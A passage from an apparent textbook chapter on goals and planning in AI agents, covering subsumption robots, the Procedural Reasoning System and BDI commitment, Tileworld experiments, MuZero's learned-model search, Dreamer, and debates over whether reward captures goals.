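Herbert's arm starts to move because the wheels have stopped, without any message from the behaviour that steers towards the can. So if someone puts a can straight into Herbert's hand, the fingers still close and the arm pulls back, because the controller doesn't require the earlier steps to have happened. PLANEX gave Shakey some of this flexibility by checking a model to see which conditions of a plan already held, whereas Herbert's behaviours respond directly to the sensors.

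### A goal in the wiring

Nothing in Herbert represents "collect cans". The goal is implicit in the choice of triggers, and achieving it depends on facts about offices, where a robot that has lined itself up with a can and stopped will usually find the can within reach. Allen's tendency to avoid things is also built into its wiring, but Pathplan holds an explicit goal of two numbers. This gives Allen a small version of Shakey's weakness. If the wheels slip, Integrate still counts the distance as covered, and the robot stops in the wrong place.

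Herbert can handle a change if its sensors detect it and the robot already has a suitable response. If someone slides the can along the desk while the robot approaches, the next laser reading gives the new position. Herbert can run into trouble when one reading has two possible causes. Stationary wheels may mean that a can is within reach, or that the robot has caught on a chair leg. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat quotes Hartley, an engineer who had tried the subsumption architecture and found it seldom useful to let behaviours communicate through the world, because very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts.

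These problems may partly explain why Herbert was unreliable. According to Gat, there is no record of it ever retrieving a can from start to finish without a flaw, and no other subsumption robot had matched its abilities by the time of Gat's review. Herbert is therefore good evidence that a goal can be spread over many behaviours with no central plan, but not that this approach is dependable.

Giving Herbert a new goal means rebuilding parts of it. To make it collect coffee cups, someone would have to replace the part that recognises cans and probably the parts that position the hand, though the trip home could stay as it is. More changes might be needed, since Hartley complained that upper layers interfere with the insides of lower ones, so a small change low down can force a redesign of the whole controller. Tooth, a more reliable small robot from 1989, fetched foam cups and carried them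 to a light bulb. It ran dozens of trials without failing, on two processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. Its higher layers advised the lower ones instead of overriding them. But as Gat notes, changing its task still meant rewriting its control program, whereas Shakey's operator only had to type another formula.

### Brooks's case against representation

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks concluded from robots like Allen and Herbert that most of intelligence needs no internal model of the world. He argued partly from evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that could move and survive in a changing environment, while language and expert reasoning appeared only very recently. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once the older abilities exist, so researchers should begin by building something like an insect.

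Brooks also thought that AI researchers were doing the hard part themselves. A researcher would decide which facts about a problem mattered and give the program a tidy description, so the program only had to search for a solution. Brooks regarded choosing the relevant facts as the essence of intelligence. Shakey, with its plain painted boxes and list of 170 statements, is open to this criticism, although its vision routines did have to extract some facts from pictures.

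Brooks's robots best support his engineering argument, which is that a stored model takes time to build and goes out of date, and a robot that can look again doesn't need one. He summed this up by calling the world its own best model. He added that any central purpose such a robot seems to have is in the observer's description, because the robot contains only separate behaviours competing to control the motors.

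The conclusion depends heavily on what counts as a representation. Allen's Sonar module makes a map of nearby obstacles, and Integrate keeps its running total. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, points out that the wires in such robots carry messages that vary with things in the world. If that is enough for representation, Brooks's robots use representations too. Kirsh therefore thinks the real dispute is about concepts. For Kirsh, having a concept means being able to recognise a property that different things share and to consider whether something else might have it.

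### Kirsh's reply

Kirsh grants that behaviour without concepts can go surprisingly far, and uses jigsaw puzzles to explain why. The shape of a gap determines whether a piece fits, and a correct placement never spoils a later one, so the player doesn't need to look ahead. If two pieces look equally good, the player can try one and see where it catches. Kirsh calls such behaviour situation-determined. It works wherever the sensors can pick up enough cues and a wrong move does no lasting harm.

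Making tea, by contrast, requires information about things that are absent, such as how many cups to put out for guests who may be in another room. It also requires information about things that haven't happened yet, such as how to stack the plates so they don't fall on the way to the parlour. Dealing with other people often requires information about the hypothetical as well, such as how someone would take a remark. Kirsh's other examples include following a new recipe, working out how much paper will wrap a parcel, and making room in a refrigerator for a pot.

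For a purely reactive machine, the argument about absent things is close to a proof. Suppose a kitchen looks the same whether two guests are waiting next door or six. A policy that depends only on the current sensor readings must give the same action in both cases, and it will be wrong in at least one of them. A machine with memory can avoid this by storing the number of guests when they arrive. Kirsh accepts that finite-state machines can store such information and can even encode a simple future. He thinks they become unreliable when the present is compatible with many futures that call for different actions, because the machine then has to weigh the possibilities.

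Recovery from failure poses a similar difficulty. When the standard fixes don't work on a broken radio, a good repairer reasons about how the radio works to choose what to test next. A robot built in Brooks's way has a short list of responses, but the same visible failure can need different repairs. Allen's search for a new corridor is a good response to a phantom corridor behind a wall, but it would be useless if a wheel had jammed.

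Kirsh is less convincing on whether the missing information must take the form of concepts. Kirsh often argues only that it is hard to see how else a machine could do these things, and allows that a system might have the abilities of a concept user without containing any identifiable symbols. Later theorems address the separate question of whether an agent with many goals must at least contain a world model. Kirsh has a better argument against the claim that concepts are too slow for everyday action. A speaker chooses among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds, presumably using concepts.

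Kirsh also reads the evolutionary record differently. Language let people store what they learned and pass it on, which spreads abilities much faster than genes do. On this reading, the late and rapid rise of reasoning is a sign of how much representation adds, not evidence that reasoning is simple. Brooks's inference then looks weak, because a short time between two stages of evolution is little evidence of how hard the second is to engineer.

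Robot builders ended up combining reactive control with planning. Gat describes how at least three groups independently arrived at nearly the same design around 1990, with fast reactive control at the bottom, a slow planner at the top, and a sequencer between them that chooses which behaviour runs next. Like Brooks's robots, the bottom layer stores as little as possible. The sequencer holds memories of the past and the planner makes predictions, the kinds of information that Kirsh said reactive robots would lack. Even simple navigation benefits from some memory. A smooth wall can reflect sonar away from the robot and seem to vanish, but a robot that remembers the wall from a moment ago won't drive into it. In one of the three designs, Connell used a form of subsumption for the sequencer and put a planner above it.

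## The Procedural Reasoning System: when to keep a plan and when to drop it

A robot that can both plan and react still needs a rule for how long to keep a plan. Shakey's PLANEX could repeat a step at a locked door indefinitely, while Allen gave up its destination after standing idle for a few seconds. An agent that never reconsiders will carry on with plans that events have made useless. But thinking takes time and the world changes meanwhile, so an agent that always reconsiders has to start thinking again before it has done anything. Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers (1987) point out in *Reasoning and Planning in Dynamic Domains* that an agent that made no assumptions about its surroundings would have little chance of ever acting.

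### Bratman's answer

The philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of human intention bears directly on this problem. In a passage that Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) quote, Bratman compares wanting to play basketball this afternoon with intending to. The desire has to compete with other desires, but once the person intends to play, the matter is settled, so they normally stop weighing the pros and cons and just play when the afternoon comes.

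In Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency*, an agent that has made a plan in advance must also find the means to carry it out, and can reject options that conflict with it. Someone who intends to play basketball at three o'clock has to work out how to get to the court. They can also turn down a dentist's appointment at half past three without weighing it against the game. This saves a lot of thought, which matters to any agent with limited time.

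*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into a software design in which a major function of plans is to limit further reasoning. A quick test discards options that conflict with existing plans, but an override lets some of them through for a proper comparison. Intentions are therefore stable, but the agent can still revise them.

### Inside PRS

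The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) came from SRI, which had also built Shakey. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) reports tests of PRS on a robot called Flakey. PRS is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, meaning that it keeps separate records of the system's beliefs, its goals and the plans it has committed to.

The beliefs are logical statements in a database, much like Shakey's model. The goals can describe a condition to achieve, to test or to keep true over a period. The plan library holds procedures that people have written in advance. Each plan has a condition that says when it is useful and a body that lists subgoals, such as "valve closed", instead of fixed movements. The fourth component, the intention structure, holds the plans that PRS has adopted, including any that it has suspended. An interpreter runs the system by repeating one short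 cycle:

1. It records new sensor readings, messages and goals.
2. It finds the plans whose conditions match them. It only compares patterns and makes no logical deductions, which keeps this step fast.
3. It chooses a plan. Metalevel plans, which are plans about PRS's own beliefs, goals and intentions, can make this choice. Without one, the interpreter picks at random.
4. It adds the chosen plan to the intention structure. A plan that responds to a new event starts a new intention, while a plan for a subgoal joins the intention that needs it.
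5. It executes one step of one intention, which either performs an action or posts a new subgoal.

PRS therefore starts to act when it has worked out only the first part of a plan. It also looks for new events after every action, which puts a limit on how long an event can go unnoticed. Suppose the longest action takes *p* seconds, matching plans to one event takes *t* seconds, and at most *n* events arrive per second. During a delay of *D* seconds up to *nD* events arrive, so the longest delay satisfies *D* = *p* + *nDt*, which gives

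*D* = *p* ÷ (1 − *nt*)

If *p* and *t* are both 0.1 seconds and five events arrive per second, PRS notices each event within 0.2 seconds. The guarantee fails if events arrive faster than PRS can match them, and it covers only noticing an event, not responding to it. Ingrand and Georgeff (1990) stress in *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems* that a full response can take arbitrarily long unless the programmer also limits the time that the metalevel plans spend on decisions.

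### A fault on the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle's reaction control system was a set of small jets that turned the craft in space. Helium pushed fuel and oxidiser out of their tanks towards the jets. Regulators reduced the helium's pressure from about 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi) to about 245. Each tank had two supply lines, A and B. In *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, Georgeff and Ingrand connected two copies of PRS to a simulator of this system. The first, RCS, held the malfunction procedures from the shuttle's manuals. The second, INTERFACE, interpreted the sensor readings and prompted the astronauts to move the valve switches.

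Suppose the regulator on the fuel tank's A line fails. The pressure rises past 300 psi and sets off an alarm, which triggers a plan in RCS to confirm the reading. INTERFACE checks its sensors and confirms that the pressure is above 300 psi. RCS adopts a plan with subgoals to close both valves. The B valve is already closed, so that subgoal needs no action. After the astronaut closes the A valve, another plan opens the B valve to supply the tank through the working regulator. The last step is to put the B valve under the control of the shuttle's computers, but they would shut it again while the pressure was above 300 psi, so RCS suspends the intention until the pressure falls.

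Suppose a sensor on the oxidiser tank jams at 170 psi during this wait and sets off a low-pressure alarm. Georgeff and Ingrand trace this fault separately, but PRS's default rules determine what happens when it interrupts the first procedure. RCS starts a new intention and requests the oxidiser pressure from INTERFACE. INTERFACE has already begun its own check, because the tank's other sensor reads 245 psi. If it answered the request at once, it would average the two readings and report 207 psi. A metalevel plan prevents this by putting safety checks ahead of other intentions. The check waits a few seconds in case the mismatch is temporary, then rejects the reading outside normal limits. INTERFACE reports 245 psi, and RCS determines that the alarm was false. When the fuel pressure drops below 300 psi, the suspended intention becomes active again and RCS completes the first procedure.

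The sensor check can reject a correct reading. This would happen if the pressure had really fallen to 170 and the other sensor had jammed at 245. The flaw came from the procedures on which PRS was based, since astronauts and mission controllers used the same rule.

Ingrand and Georgeff tested PRS on a simulator for about six minutes with three kinds of fault. They estimated that the same computer could have handled the faults three times faster than real time, but thought that PRS was not yet reliable enough for use in space.

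### When to give up

Once PRS has chosen a plan for a goal, by default it looks for another only if that plan fails. Georgeff and Ingrand (1989), in *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System*, accept that this sometimes means using an inferior plan, because a fast-changing world leaves no time to reassess everything. If the plan fails, PRS tries each of the other applicable plans once, then drops the goal. It doesn't wait to prove the goal impossible, since it rarely has enough information to do so. A second attempt at the same plan might succeed, but a system that always retries can go on forever. A metalevel plan can still trigger another attempt if there is some reason to expect a different result.

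Agents could follow different rules for keeping or dropping a plan. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, analysed intention by stating when an agent can drop its goals. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, took up the idea and defined three strategies in a logic of branching time, where each branch is a possible future. In the table, φ is the outcome the agent intends, BEL means that the agent believes something, and "optional ◇φ" means that φ comes true at some point on at least one branch.

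| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until | In formal terms |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has achieved the outcome | BEL(φ) |
| Single-minded | it believes that, or no longer believes the outcome is possible | BEL(φ) or not BEL(optional ◇φ) |
| Open-minded | it believes that, or no longer has the outcome as a goal | BEL(φ) or not GOAL(optional ◇φ) |

Suppose an astronaut sends a robot to fetch a wrench. If the astronaut no longer needs the wrench, an open-minded robot can stop as soon as it deletes the goal, but a single-minded one must still bring it. If the robot learns that the wrench has drifted off into space, either kind can stop. The open-minded robot can do so because Rao and Georgeff allow an agent to have only goals that it believes possible. The same requirement means that a blind robot must go on believing it can get the wrench for as long as it keeps the intention.

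Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. From this they prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded. The proof doesn't use the axiom that connects intentions to actions, so it would hold even for an agent that did nothing about its intention. The agent will actually succeed only if its beliefs are true, which no commitment strategy can ensure. They acknowledge both limits, and add conditions about acting on intentions and preserving beliefs to get a more useful theorem. They also suggest mixing strategies, so that an agent could be open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means.

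### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Experiments can partly answer how often an agent should reconsider its plan. Tileworld is a simulated grid on which an agent scores points by filling holes, while objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before they reconsider, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. Bold agents did better than cautious ones when the world changed slowly and worse when it changed fast.

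A small calculation shows why, and why the time spent planning also matters. Suppose an agent only has to reach a hole, every hole is twelve moves away, and each move takes four seconds. Holes vanish at random, but there is always another one. The bold agent plans once and walks the whole way even if the hole has gone. The cautious agent plans again before every move and switches to a new hole if the old one has vanished.

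| Time to make a plan | Average life of a hole | Bold agent, holes per hour | Cautious agent, holes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 minutes | 68 | 57 |
| 1 second | 30 seconds | 14 | 17 |
| 4 seconds | 10 minutes | 63 | 34 |
| 4 seconds | 30 seconds | 12 | 4 |

If planning is quick, the better policy depends on how fast the world changes, but if planning is slow, the bold agent wins in both worlds. The cautious agent then needs 96 seconds to complete a trip, and most short-lived holes are gone by that time. A cautious agent can also switch to a nearer hole when one appears, an advantage the example leaves out.

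In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to manage its fuel and build stockpiles of tiles. The experiment ran 51 trials of each combination of 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change. On average, the most committed agent beat the least committed one at every rate. The *t* statistic, which divides the gap between them by its estimated random error, was 1.1 in the slowest world, rose to 7.0 at a middling speed and fell to 0.7 in the fastest. The gaps at the two extremes could therefore easily be due to chance.

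Pollack explains the rise and fall by two opposing effects. As the world changes faster, an agent loses more by taking time to reconsider, but a committed agent also loses more with each opportunity it ignores. Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack found no speed at which cautious agents did better than bold ones, possibly because Pollack used the filter from Bratman's design, whose override lets a committed agent respond to important new options. Both experiments support some commitment, but the best amount depends on the environment. A programmer can adjust the amount in PRS by changing the conditions under which metalevel plans run. PRS is cautious if these plans run often and bold if they run rarely.

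### Are these really beliefs and intentions?

Words like "belief" and "intention" may be only impressive labels for ordinary data. Georgeff and Ingrand themselves call an intention "directly analogous to a process in a conventional programming system". If a programmer renamed the database "table A" and the intention structure "job queue", PRS would run exactly as before.

That is true, but Bratman's theory describes intentions by what they do, so the structures can be compared with the theory under any name. Adopting a plan in PRS leads to further reasoning about means, because each subgoal sets off a search for a plan that achieves it. An adopted plan also guides action over time. If someone deleted the suspended intention in the shuttle example, the B valve would never come under the computers' control. An adopted plan differs from an ordinary process because it is tied to a goal. PRS skips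 a subgoal that is already true, as it did with the closed valve, and tries another plan if the first one fails, whereas an ordinary program usually stops with an error.

The match with Bratman's filter is weaker. PRS doesn't reopen the choice of means, but its basic interpreter has no general test for whether a new plan conflicts with the old ones. Programmers have to supply such tests through metalevel plans. PRS's beliefs are also limited by human standards. A fact that follows from the database but isn't stored there triggers no plan until some other plan deduces it. "Intention" thus describes what the structure does in PRS fairly well, while "belief" is a more limited description. Neither word implies that PRS has experiences or cares about the shuttle.

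### Persistence and goals

Persistence helps to distinguish what a system aims at from what it merely causes. Rao and Georgeff give the example of a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that it will hurt, but doesn't intend the pain. On the shuttle, a valve's indicator shows a striped pattern for about two seconds while the valve is moving. If the valve fails to close, PRS warns the astronaut and looks for another plan to close it. If the valve closes without the stripes appearing, PRS does nothing to produce them, although its actions normally cause both.

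An agent needs a stored intention only when its current observations don't show what remains to be done. A thermostat keeps working toward its goal without one, because every new reading shows the error until the room is warm. In the shuttle procedure, however, a fuel pressure of 290 psi doesn't show that somebody still has to hand over the B valve, so PRS must keep a record of that through the interruption. Agents built on language models can lose their goals in long runs because they lack a reliable record of this kind.

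Persistence is weak evidence of a goal if it consists only of repetition. A program stuck in a loop is persistent, and so is a robot that keeps pushing at a locked door. PRS gives better evidence because it tries other means when one fails and stops when it records the outcome as achieved, even if someone else achieved it. But like Shakey, it determines success from its database, so a faulty indicator can make it drop the subgoal of closing a valve that is still open.

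## MuZero: planning by search in a learned model

PRS took its plans from the shuttle's manuals, and programmers wrote Shakey's operators by hand. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero instead learned a model of each game by playing, and searched that model for its next move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, didn't give MuZero the rules, and its only measure of success was reward.

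### Reward, return and value

In reinforcement learning, the environment is always in some state. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which may be zero or negative. The agent learns to collect as much reward as it can over time, usually with later rewards counted for less. This discounted total is the return:

return = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

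Here *r*₁ is the next reward, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. A state can bring no reward and still have a high value because it leads to a reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts confusing reward with value first in a list of practical pitfalls.

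An agent can learn values by correcting each estimate with the next one:

new value = old value + step size × (reward + γ × value of the next state − old value)

Suppose a robot goes from a hall to a corridor and then to a charger, where it receives a reward of 1 and the run ends. All values start at 0, γ is 0.9 and the step size is 0.5. On the first run, the hall's value stays at 0 because the corridor's value is still 0 when the robot enters it. The corridor's value then rises to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. On the second run, the hall's value rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225 and the corridor's to 0.75. After many runs, the two values approach 0.9 and 1. Value spreads backwards from the reward, much as STRIPS worked backwards from its goal, but the robot has to repeat the trip many times.

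This update needs only a record of what happened. A model-free agent uses such updates to learn which actions are best, often by keeping a value for each action in each state. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this kind of agent has no separate model of the environment, while a model-based agent also learns to predict the next state and the reward. If someone moves the charger to another room, a model-free robot has to learn new values by trial and error, but a model-based robot that has learned the layout can correct one prediction and work out a new route.

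### Three networks and a hidden state

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, planned with a perfect simulator of the game's rules. MuZero replaced the simulator with neural networks that it trained together:

| Network | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Recent observations, such as board positions or video frames | A hidden state, which is an array of numbers |
| Dynamics | A hidden state and a possible action | The predicted reward and the next hidden state |
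| Prediction | A hidden state | A policy (a probability for each action) and a value |

Only the representation network receives observations. To look several moves ahead, MuZero feeds each new hidden state back into the dynamics network with another possible action. It checks for illegal moves only in the real position. Further ahead, it relies on the policy network, which soon learns to give illegal moves almost no probability because they never occur in real games.

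### A search with two actions

Trying every sequence of moves would take far too long, so MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible futures in repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the present state and follows the action with the highest score until it reaches an action it hasn't tried. The score is:

score = *Q* + *P* × *c* × √*N* ÷ (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average return of earlier simulations that took this action in this state, or 0 if there were none. *P* is the probability that the policy gives the action. *n* is the number of simulations that have taken the action, and *N* is the total for all actions in this state. The factor *c* equals 1.25 plus the logarithm of (*N* + 19,653) ÷ 19,652, so it stays very close to 1.25 in a short search. The first term favours actions that have led to high returns, and the second favours actions that have a high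 probability under the policy or have had few simulations.

At the untried action, the dynamics network predicts a reward and a new hidden state, and the prediction network estimates that state's value, *v*. MuZero then backs up the result. If the simulation is *l* steps long, its return from the starting state is

*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + … + γ^(*l*−1)*r*ₗ + γ^*l* *v*

and the first action's average becomes (*nQ* + *G*) ÷ (*n* + 1). MuZero updates the actions further down the path in the same way, counting the return from each one's own position.

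Suppose a game offers a coin nearby and a door. The policy gives the coin a probability of 0.8 and the door 0.2. According to the dynamics network, the coin brings a reward of 0.3 and nothing afterwards, while the door brings nothing on the first step and 1 on the second. The value network badly underrates the state behind the door, at 0.2. Let γ be 0.9, and let there be only one way to continue after each first move. (MuZero also rescales *Q* by the lowest and highest values in the tree, which the example leaves out.)

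Both scores start at 0, and we assume the search breaks the tie in favor of the coin. The table shows the search at some later points, with the coin's figure first in each pair.

| Simulation | Earlier visits | *Q* | Score | Action chosen | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0.30, 0 | 0.80, 0.25 | Coin | 0.30 |
| 8 | 7, 0 | 0.30, 0 | 0.63, 0.66 | Door | 0.18 |
| 9 | 7, 1 | 0.30, 0.18 | 0.65, 0.53 | Coin | 0.30 |
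| 13 | 11, 1 | 0.30, 0.18 | 0.59, 0.61 | Door | 0.90 |
| 14 | 11, 2 | 0.30, 0.54 | 0.60, 0.84 | Door | 0.90 |
| 50 | 11, 38 | 0.30, 0.88 | 0.88, 0.93 | Door | 0.90 |

The door looks worse than the coin on its first visit, because the simulation stops just behind it and relies on the value of 0.2. The second visit goes one step further and reaches the predicted reward of 1. From then on every simulation takes the door. After 50 simulations, the number MuZero used in Atari games, the coin has 11 visits and the door 39. The door therefore has 78% of the visits, although the policy favoured the coin by 80 to 20.

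MuZero picks its actual move at random, with probabilities proportional to these counts. Later in Atari training, it first raises the counts to the fourth power, which makes the probability of choosing the door more than 99%. After the move, it searches again from the new observation. Shakey's designers had decided against making a new plan after every action because it would take too long, but a standard MuZero search in Go took about a tenth of a second.

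### Training towards the search's own results

MuZero stores its games and trains on short stretches of them. It runs the dynamics network five steps forward along the actions it really took, and compares the predictions at each step with three targets. The predicted reward should match the reward that actually came. The policy should match the search's visit counts, so in the example the training pushes the door's probability from 0.2 towards 0.78. In board games the value should match the final result. In Atari it should match the rewards of the next *n* steps plus the search's own estimate of what follows:

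value target = *u*₁ + γ*u*₂ + … + γ^(*n*−1)*u*ₙ + γ^*n* ν

Here the *u*'s are real rewards and ν is the average return from the search that MuZero ran *n* steps later. Training reduces the sum of the three errors plus a small penalty on large network weights.

The next search then begins with a better policy, so it spends fewer simulations on the coin and can look further past the door. If the door turns out to be locked in the actual game, the reward doesn't arrive, and training adjusts the dynamics network to stop predicting it. These corrections stop once training ends, so a trained MuZero whose networks fail to register the lock could choose the door again and again, as PLANEX could at Shakey's locked door, even though MuZero makes a new plan every time.

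### What the model can leave out

MuZero's hidden state only has to support predictions of reward, value and policy. It doesn't have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen. If the colour of a wall never affects the score, the model can ignore it.

That saves a lot of capacity compared with predicting every pixel, but it ties the model to one reward. Shakey's list of positions would work equally well for fetching a box or blocking a door. But a MuZero that learned only what matters for collecting coins may have no information about the walls if someone later wants it to find a blue wall. It still has a world model in the sense that matters here, because it can predict the results of its actions, though only in terms of what its training rewarded.

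### Results in 2019

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, on the usual scale where random play counts as zero. It beat the best earlier program, the model-free R2D2, in 42 of those games. Planners had previously led in board games and model-free agents in Atari, and no single program had combined the strengths of both. However, MuZero's dynamics network gave only one outcome for each action, and its design did not directly cover games with hidden information, such as poker.

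More search made the trained MuZero much stronger in Go, even at ten seconds per move. In Atari, the gains were small and levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero still played Atari well when Schrittwieser and colleagues limited it to a single simulation, so that it followed the policy network alone. They suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training.

### Search for learning and search for acting

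Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* by removing search from different parts of MuZero. They used eight tasks, including 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Atari games and simulated robots. A score of 0% matches an untrained policy, and a score of 100% matches the full program.

| Version | Where it uses full search | Median score |
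|---|---|---|
| One-Step | Nowhere; it looks one step ahead to compute training targets | 46.7% |
| Data | Choosing moves during training | 66.7% |
| Learn | Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Learn+Data | Both of these | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Both of these, and choosing moves in the final test | 100% |

Search during training thus added about 44 points, and search in the final test added about 10. During training, search provides better targets, which improve the policy directly. It also chooses better moves, which take the agent to situations it would otherwise seldom reach and so couldn't learn about.

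Search at test time made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where a two-jointed arm has to swing upright. The search used for training rarely had to be deep. Looking just two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, which people usually think require long-range planning. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that many popular tests may not require much sophisticated reasoning, so these results don't show that planning while acting is generally of little use.

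Even with a perfect simulator, performance collapsed when the researchers replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries all the actions. The value network made its largest errors on actions the policy was very unlikely to take, and breadth-first search favored those actions when their values were overestimated. In a small version of Pac-Man with unfamiliar mazes, search in the learned model improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations, but further simulations reduced it. Search with the perfect simulator helped more, but the agent still scored far below one that had trained on those mazes.

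These results make it harder to say when a system is planning. The full MuZero plans each move. Without the search, the trained policy no longer plans by any explicit procedure, although its behaviour is largely a product of earlier planning. Some other networks have learned to plan internally without a built-in search. The distinction also matters in philosophy, where Patrick Butlin has argued that agents that search ahead in a model can act for reasons.

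### Model-based agents in 2025 and 2026

Newer agents use learned models to plan at the moment of action or to generate simulated experience for training, a distinction Zhu (2026) draws in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Dreamer, described by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, trains on simulated experience. Its world model generates sequences of 16 steps, a "critic" network estimates their value, and an "actor" network learns from them which actions to take. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions without looking ahead.

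Dreamer handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and it beat MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computing power. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. This requires a chain of twelve items, such as wood, tools and iron, and Dreamer succeeded in every training run. Dreamer's model, unlike MuZero's, learns to reconstruct what the agent observes, and Dreamer's performance depended more on this than on predicting reward. Hamrick and colleagues had found that reconstruction made little difference to MuZero, so how much a model should leave out seems to depend on the rest of the agent.

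Its successor, Dreamer 4, trained without playing the real game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then let it practise inside its own model. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long test games and found diamonds in 0.7%. The model was accurate enough for a person to play inside it and complete 14 of 16 set tasks, such as building a wall. The low diamond rate shows that long chains of actions practised in the model were still hard to complete in the game.

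Recent work also uses tree search. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) replaces MuZero's single hidden state with a set of separate objects. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach et al., 2025), a language model reads a game's rules and some sample play, then writes the world model as a Python program for tree search to use. This played better than asking the language model for moves directly. But *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) shows that a program can predict random play accurately and still be a poor basis for planning, because a rule that random players hardly ever trigger may decide a game between good players.

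### Is reward a goal?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising expected total reward. If this is right, a designer can give an agent any goal by choosing a suitable reward.

On one reading, the hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that any fixed rule of behaviour maximises some reward, such as one that gives +1 whenever the agent follows the rule and −1 otherwise. By that standard, the heater that always adds 1.5 degrees is a perfect maximiser, because it gets +1 every time. Some reward would fit Taylor's weighted roulette wheel as well, so finding one that fits a machine's behaviour can't show that the machine has a goal.

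*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes the reward hypothesis more specific by treating goals as preferences between possible outcomes. According to Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan's *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the 2022 paper shows that a reward can capture such preferences exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Four come from the standard theory of expected utility, and the fifth concerns how preferences treat delay.

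Abel and colleagues doubt that every reasonable goal satisfies the axioms. The completeness axiom requires the agent to rank any two outcomes or count them as equally good. Some philosophers think that values such as happiness and justice can't always be compared on one scale, but an agent that scores outcomes with a single number has to compare them anyway.

Another axiom, independence, rules out some attitudes to risk. Many people would choose a guaranteed $1 million over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but would also choose a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. If *U* is the worth of each prize and winning nothing is worth 0, the first choice requires 0.11*U*($1 million) to exceed 0.10*U*($5 million), and the second requires the reverse, so no reward for the prizes can produce both choices. This is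 the Allais paradox, and a designer who wanted an agent to be cautious in this way couldn't express that preference as an ordinary reward.

These are good objections to the claim that reward can express *all* goals, but they matter little for MuZero, because winning at Go and scoring points in Pac-Man fit the axioms well enough. Abel and colleagues want researchers to know what reward leaves out and to stay open to other ways of stating goals, not to abandon reward.

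### What the trained network seeks

Even if a designer can express a goal as reward, the trained agent may not pursue reward. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that researchers use "goal" both for maximising return and for particular accomplishments, such as getting to the refrigerator. A reward for reaching the refrigerator could produce an agent that seeks the refrigerator but has no representation of reward.

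In the full MuZero, predicted reward guides action. If someone altered the dynamics network so that it predicted a reward of 0 behind the door instead of 1, the search in the example would choose the coin. But the search uses predictions, not the real reward, so MuZero would go on playing as before if the programmers stopped training and switched that reward off.

Once trained, Dreamer's actor depends on reward even less. It would choose the same actions if someone deleted the critic and the part of the model that predicts reward. Reward explains how the actor came to behave as it does, as natural selection explains a bird's nest-building, but the actor needn't represent reward as something to seek. Its network might represent an outcome that it steers towards, though only investigating the network could establish this, and that outcome can differ from the one the designers rewarded.

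A trained MuZero or Dreamer has to be trained again to pursue a new goal. The code world models avoid much of this retraining. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which one function returns the payoffs at the end of a game. If a programmer swaps the payoffs for winning and losing, tree search can start playing to lose on the next move, without any training.

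## A Sokoban player that learned to plan without being given a planner

MuZero learned its model of each game, but its designers wrote the tree search that used the model. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* whether training could produce the planning as well. They trained a neural network on the puzzle game Sokoban without giving it a model or a search procedure, and found that it behaved much like a planner. Other researchers have since examined networks of this design and found that they store routes for the boxes many moves before the boxes travel along them.

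### Boxes that nobody can pull

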